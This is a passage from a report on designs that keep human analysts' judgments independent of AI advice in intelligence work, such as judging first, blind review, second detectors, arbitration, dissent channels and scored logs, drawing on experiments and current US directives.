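The most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest rating of the five conditions. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. A manager who judged the technique by asking staff might therefore drop the version that worked.

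An AI devil's advocate can also make people too suspicious of AI advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), individuals who faced one were less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

### Speaking for a junior member

Everyone in those groups had equal standing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) created a difference in rank by dividing 96 Korean participants into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors decided whether the junior would get a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to favour a cautious option and the junior to favour a bolder one.

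Every group completed one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinions. The seniors didn't know about these messages, so the junior could disagree without being identified.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI relaying the junior's views |
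|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Overall experience | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors but made them feel less safe. They saw the seniors dismiss their ideas as coming from an AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Counterarguments that came only from the AI worked better, partly because the junior was no longer the only one disagreeing.

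Only 12 juniors used each version, so the averages are uncertain. Neither version made much difference to the decisions, which followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The options also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether more dissent would have led to better choices.

A relay has another drawback in intelligence work. It could have hidden the identity of the Unit 8200 sergeant who warned about Hamas's drills, but then her superiors could not have asked her what she had seen, and they would have had less reason to take the warning seriously.

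### Objections to a designer's plan

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested an AI critic on an open-ended problem. They asked 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report potholes and other local problems. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their work unaided, 15 followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI agent on behalf of those people. All 45 then revised their designs.

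| Result | Unaided review | Written prompts | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited per student | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas per student | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ideas deleted by the whole group | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Changed their thinking about the design (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Students edited significantly more with either the AI critic or the written prompts than when they reviewed unaided, but the critic did not significantly outperform the prompts. A good checklist may therefore provide much of the benefit at almost no cost. The critic did raise concerns that neither of the other groups thought of. One student had planned to merge duplicate reports automatically, but kept each resident's name on the report after the critic objected that people might feel ignored.

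Nobody judged whether the revised designs were better. Some students said they felt more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas, but Han and Martelaro warn that invented objections are no substitute for asking real residents. Analysts could make the same mistake if they treat a judgment as well tested because it held up against a model's objections.

### What a machine dissenter avoids and what it shares

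Unlike Israel's border observers or Aman's reviewers, a model has no career to protect. It can also produce objections to the thousandth report as readily as to the first. But the people in charge choose its instructions and can switch it off, so they can still limit which objections it produces.

People may also take objections less seriously when they are frequent. Some of Chiang's participants ignored the advocate once it began repeating itself. Aman's formal opposing papers carry more weight because they are rare.

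Nemeth found that the main weakness of human devil's advocates is that everyone knows they were told to disagree, and a machine has the same weakness. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a model could present genuine opposing views, but they still told it which side to oppose.

A model that examines the evidence separately and reaches a different conclusion is closer to an authentic dissenter, because people can learn something about the case from its objection. They may still discount the objection, as the panels in the Stockholm breast-screening trial seem to have done when only the AI had flagged a case.

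A model also can't contribute facts it has never received. A lone dissenter on a human team is often valuable because of something she has noticed herself, and an AI critic that reads only the finished assessment won't have that information.

### Pooling people's forecasts with a model's

People and models could also make forecasts separately and average them. How much this helps depends on how accurate each is and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the analysts' forecast is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and a model's by 8.

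| Correlation between their errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 8.5 |

An equal-weight average of the model's and analysts' forecasts is more accurate than the model alone as long as the correlation between their errors stays below about 0.58. Giving the model more weight would make combining them useful at somewhat higher correlations, but at 0.8 the analysts' forecast would add nothing.

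In breast screening, people and AI each caught cancers that the other missed, which is some evidence that they make different mistakes. But reading an image is unlike predicting what a government will do, and a model given the same news and expert commentary as the analysts may share more of their mistakes. An agency could measure how much the mistakes overlap by scoring people and models on the same questions, as long as the people forecast before they see the model's answer.

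Better models will make a simple average less useful. If the model's typical error fell to 4 points while the analysts' stayed at 10, the average would typically be off by 5.4 points even if their errors were independent, so the agency would do better to use the model's forecast alone than the simple average. Giving the analysts' forecast a small weight could still improve the result. The weight should be larger on questions where the analysts had information missing from the model's data, such as that a source had lied before.

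## Oversight designs that preserve independent checks

Averaging a person's forecast with a model's helps only if the person hasn't copied the model. Agencies can protect that independence by controlling what analysts and software receive beforehand, and by ensuring that someone acts when their conclusions differ. Six designs could restore some of the checking analysts lose when software processes the material first.

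| Design | Check it restores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a human judgment before showing the AI's | A second opinion formed without the first | Analysts' time and patience |
| Blind human review of a random sample of unflagged material | Someone reading what the software passed over | Many hours spent on harmless cases |
| A second detector with different data or methods | Colleagues who notice different things | More false alarms |
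| Arbitration when the human and the AI disagree | Argument between people who reached different conclusions | Senior analysts' time |
| A dissent channel whose recipient must answer in writing | A junior analyst's ability to make a superior give reasons | Senior officers' time |
| Separate logs of AI and human contributions, scored later | Finding out who was right | Record-keeping and follow-up |

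Blind review is most useful for finding missed cases, because most of the other designs work only on material that has already been flagged. Recording a human judgment first protects analysts from bad AI advice, but it may not make them more accurate overall when the AI is usually right.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The analyst reads the evidence, records a conclusion and the main reason for it, and only then sees the AI's answer. She can still change her mind, but the software keeps both versions.

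Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had some trainee teachers in China judge how to handle a classroom problem before they saw AI advice, and showed others the advice first. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the same two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, made the same comparison with 70 doctors diagnosing written cases.

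| Accuracy | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, when the AI was wrong | 37% | 54% |
| Teachers, when the AI was right | 66% | 65% |
| Radiologists, when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Radiologists, when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Doctors, overall score | 85% | 82% |

The radiologists' figures cover findings that experts seldom dispute. Only the first difference in the table is clearly larger than chance could explain.

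For the teachers, judging first raised accuracy by 16 percentage points when the AI's advice was wrong and lowered it by 1 point when the advice was right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy if the AI were wrong more than about 6% of the time. For the radiologists, the gain was 4 points and the loss 2, so the AI would have to be wrong more than about a third of the time. These break-even points are rough, but they suggest why the same procedure can help in one setting and not in another.

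Judging first can also slow people down. The doctors who did it averaged 688 seconds a case, against 631 for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the judge-first average was 723 seconds, 15% longer than the other group's, and the difference was statistically significant. The extra time did not improve accuracy, and the doctors who judged first did somewhat worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The radiologists took about the same time either way.

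The AI alone did about as well as either group of doctors, so seeing its answer early did them little harm. Analysts would need more protection from the software's mistakes if their opponent had learned to evade it.

Even if judging first doesn't improve the analyst's final answer, it gives the agency a separate judgment to compare with the AI's. The analyst may make little use of that comparison herself. The radiologists who had judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and they kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. Someone else therefore needs to look at the conflicts.

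An independent check also requires that the AI not see the analyst's answer. Everett and colleagues tried to keep doctors from copying the AI by having some of them judge first, but found that the AI copied the doctors, who had given it their diagnoses along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

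The software should also block access to the AI until the analyst has answered, and let her answer "can't tell". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), just having the option to consult an AI made people almost completely unwilling to leave a question unanswered.

If this design fails, it will most likely be because busy analysts type in any first answer to get past the screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the steps that best reduced over-reliance on AI were often the ones users found frustrating. An agency could limit the requirement to questions where a mistake would do serious harm.

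### Blind review of unflagged material

Reviewers read a random sample of cases without knowing which ones the AI flagged. The sample should include some flagged cases, because otherwise reviewers will know that the AI cleared every case in it.

An experiment at Microsoft suggests that analysts catch more of an AI's mistakes when its verdict is hidden from them. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts sort 25 suspicious emails each. One was a malicious email that the AI had supposedly judged harmless. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed this email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without AI. The two groups also read their emails in different orders, which may account for part of the gap.

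Bono, who was testing his employer's product, recommends letting the software close cases without analysts when it calls an email harmless, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. That makes sense if the only alternative is to show analysts the verdict, but an agency could hide it instead. Analysts who worked without AI caught 83% of the malicious emails that the AI had called harmless.

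They also wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the AI's correct verdict. Among 1,000 cleared emails containing one real attack, they would probably find the attack but also raise about 350 false alarms. The experiment rewarded them four times as much for spotting a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one, which may have made them unusually suspicious.

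A simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments also supports reviewing more than the cases AI flags. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by checking only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, only 21 reached the target by checking flagged cases alone.

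Random samples are much less informative when threats are rare. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 998,991 unflagged events in the first section's example and find no threats, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1,000 remain. To bring that limit below ten, they would have to read about 259,000 events. An agency can improve its chances of finding missed threats by sampling more cases just below the threshold, but it should keep part of the sample random in case the detector gives some threats very low scores.

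These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every threat they read. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study of AI-written medical notes in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been wrong, but blind human reading is clearly not a perfect standard.

### Estimating the threats that both missed

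If people search without seeing the AI's flags, the overlap between their findings and the AI's can be used to estimate roughly how many threats both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the AI finds 60 real threats, independent reviewers find 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The AI found 30 of the reviewers' 50, which suggests that it finds 60% of all threats. Its 60 threats should then be 60% of the total:

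60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different threats out of an estimated 100, which leaves about 20 that neither found. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance could put the total anywhere from about 84 to 115.

Now suppose the reviewers see the AI's flags first. They still find 50 threats, but the AI had already flagged 45 of them. The estimated total falls to 60 × 50 / 45, or about 67. Together, the AI and the reviewers have found 65 different threats, so the estimate implies that they missed only about 2. The real total is still 100, so they missed 35. Showing reviewers the flags means they find fewer of the threats the AI missed, and it also lowers the estimate of how many threats remain.

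The estimate depends on five assumptions:

- The AI and the reviewers search the same material from the same period. If reviewers read only a random sample, the calculation covers that sample, and the agency has to scale up the result.
- Neither sees the other's findings or relies on the other's tips.
- Threats don't vary much in how easy they are to find, or at least the ones that are hard for the AI aren't also hard for people.
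- Everything on either list is a real threat.
- The agency can tell when both lists contain the same threat.

The third is the hardest to meet. Suppose 50 of 100 threats are obvious and 50 are subtle, and the AI and the reviewers each find 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50 threats, and 41 are on both lists, so the estimate is 61 rather than 100. The estimate is too low even though the reviewers worked blind, because neither list includes most of the subtle threats. An agency should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

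False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If the reviewers' list also included 10 harmless cases, the estimate would be 60 × 60 / 30, or 120. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) explain this kind of inflation in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* and note that software engineers have used overlap estimates since 1992 to judge how many defects an inspection missed.

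Statistical adjustment may not correct a comparison between checks that were not independent. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined estimates of problem drug use in England made by comparing lists of people from treatment, arrest and probation records. Some people were on two lists because one service had referred them to the other, so being on one list made being on the other more likely. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000 users.

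### A second detector

A second detector should learn from different data or work differently. For example, one detector could look for unusual network traffic while the other compares building access with staff rotas. An intruder who hides from one might still trigger the other. If both learn from the same data, and that data already includes a spy's activity, both may treat that activity as normal.

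Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested how many of them AI systems could find. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

The systems still missed many of the same errors, as earlier studies of several models would predict. All eleven systems that Litvak ranked missed the same 7 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed the same error only about once in 6,500. All seven errors were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. Anomaly detectors may similarly fail to notice when an expected report doesn't arrive.

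Pooling every system's findings also creates a lot of work. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including repeats, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. The best general-purpose model cost about 30 cents a paper, while a specialist service cost about $50 but caught the most problems that no other system found.

Agencies could test their detectors with planted cases, since they would know how many there were to find. But planted threats may be easier to spot than real ones. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that it didn't reveal differences between the models.

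### Arbitration

When the analyst's first judgment conflicts with the AI's, the software sends the case to a human arbitrator who hasn't judged it. In the breast-screening trials, arbitrators dismissed many false alarms but also some correct AI flags.

Referral to a colleague should be automatic when a reviewer and the AI disagree. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who made a judgment before seeing the AI's output were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have felt less need for help because they had already committed to an answer.

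The agency also has to define what counts as a disagreement between the analyst and the AI. For an alert, it might be that one labels it a threat and the other labels it harmless. For a forecast, it could be a gap of more than 30 percentage points, and for an assessment, a different leading explanation. The definition determines the arbitration workload. If analysts disputed 35% of the AI's "harmless" verdicts, as in the Microsoft experiment, a daily sample of 200 cleared cases would produce about 70 arbitrations, which would take more than 17 hours a day at 15 minutes each.

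An arbitrator who shares the prevailing view of the enemy may side with whoever confirms it, so she should be able to order a test as well as decide who is right. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, an arbitrator could have demanded the specifications of the Italian rocket. Arbitration cannot catch a mistake that the analyst and the AI both make, so the agency also needs to recheck a few cases on which they agreed.

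### Written answers to dissent

A dissenting analyst states her evidence and what she wants done. Her objection must go to someone who can change collection priorities or deployments, and that person must reply by a deadline. They accept the objection, reject it with reasons or order a check, and say what evidence would change their mind.

The case for this design comes from past failures, not experiments. The Unit 8200 sergeant's warnings in 2023 did not get past mid-level officers. Naval intelligence never sent its reply to the 2003 warning about anti-ship missiles. If it had, the head of the Review Department could have asked what supported its assumption about Iran.

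A written reply records a commander's reasons so that another officer can test them against later evidence, though it can't make the commander change his mind. Thirty objections a month at an hour each would take less than one officer's working week, which is worth the time if even a few are important.

Recipients may send the same stock reply to everyone, so someone outside the chain of command should read a sample of the replies. The deadline for replying should depend on how soon the threat could arrive, because 30 days is too long if an attack could come the next day. Analysts may also stay silent to protect their careers.

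### Separate logs, scored later

The log records the AI model and version, the prompt, the documents it received and its answer. It also records the analyst's first judgment, her final judgment and the reasons for any change.

Records of the judgments people make before seeing the AI's advice let an agency measure how the advice changes them. Yan had such records for the teachers who judged first, so he could count how often they changed their answers after seeing the advice. Wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one 10% of the time, and right advice corrected a wrong answer 20% of the time. He couldn't make the same count for teachers who saw the advice first.

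Asking people afterwards how much AI influenced them would be a poor substitute for an independent check. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon customer reviews and AI summaries of reviews. The summaries influenced people more when shown first. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

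Once the agency learns what happened, it scores both the analyst and the AI, using Brier scores for forecasts and confirmed outcomes for alerts. If the agency follows up only the flagged cases, it will never count the AI's misses, so scoring has to include the blind sample.

Comparing the accuracy of analysts and the AI also takes many cases. Suppose an analyst is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%. If they answer different questions, the agency would need about 1,100 scored answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Scoring them on the same questions would usually take fewer. Analysts may write more cautiously if managers use the scores to decide promotions, which would defeat the purpose of recording their honest first judgments.

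### Current rules and proposals

Intelligence Community Directive 505, signed in January 2025 and later amended, binds American agencies. In it, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) makes staff responsible for analysis that uses AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected changes in performance and have a process for dealing with inaccurate outputs.

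These rules support separate logs more than the other designs, since they also require agencies to keep data traceable through AI systems as far as practicable. A citation standard signed in December 2024 also supports them because it covers AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. The directive's rules give analysts the right to disagree, but they don't require analysts to make a judgment first or assign anyone to settle the disagreement. They also don't specify blind review of material that the AI discarded, though an agency could include it in an audit. Agencies can also waive some minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days.

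The rules may change. The U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* requires the director to review or revise AI policies every year. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, notes that the agencies' policies are under review to comply with presidential instructions. In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported that the office was developing a new framework and standards to speed up the use of AI.

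The National Intelligence University researcher who warned about mainstream readings also made five recommendations in June 2026:

1. Separate AI contributions from human ones, and describe the prompts that produced the AI's output.
2. Require ways to dissent and challenge conclusions, including devil's advocates, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgment, so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusion.
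4. Train analysts to understand AI's limits and question its output.
5. Use audit logs, validation and after-action reviews to examine when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

The first and last of the five measures would support logs and scoring. The second would give analysts a way to object, but doesn't require anyone to respond. The third is sensible as long as human judgment stays separate, because different models often make the same mistake. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since experienced radiologists also missed cancers that the AI had missed. None of the five specifies whether analysts should judge before or after they see the AI's output. After-action reviews can examine only the mistakes that come to light, so they need a blind sample to find the others.

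### An example pipeline

Suppose a unit of 12 analysts watches for signs of a cross-border attack and receives 20,000 reports a day. One detector compares each report with past activity, and another looks for links to captured enemy plans. Together, the detectors flag 180 reports.

The software mixes the flagged reports with 60 unflagged ones chosen at random and hides which are which. An analyst reads each report and records whether it suggests a threat, how likely that is, and why. She then sees an AI assessment that the model produced without access to hers. The log keeps both assessments and any change she makes to her own.

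At five minutes a report, this takes 20 hours a day. If 15% of the reports lead to disagreements that each take 15 minutes to arbitrate, that adds another 9 hours. The whole process takes up nearly four of the 12 analysts. It is still a weak check on the detectors' misses. If they missed one real sign of an attack every day, the random sample would include one of those misses about every 11 months. The unit would also need to plant test cases and take extra samples from just below the threshold.

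Each kind of disagreement has one person who must act on it.

| Disagreement | Who must act | Deadline | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the analyst and the AI | Duty arbitrator, a senior analyst new to the case | 2 hours | Decide and give reasons, or order a test that would separate the explanations |
| Between the analyst and the arbitrator | Head of intelligence | 24 hours | Answer in writing and say what evidence would change the answer |
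| Either of these, if an attack could come within a day | Commander on duty | 15 minutes | Decide on precautions without waiting for the analysts to agree |

The commander could wake the troops or block a road while the arbitrator is still working out what the report means. If anyone misses a deadline, the software sends the case to that person's superior, so an officer can't end a disagreement by leaving a message unanswered.
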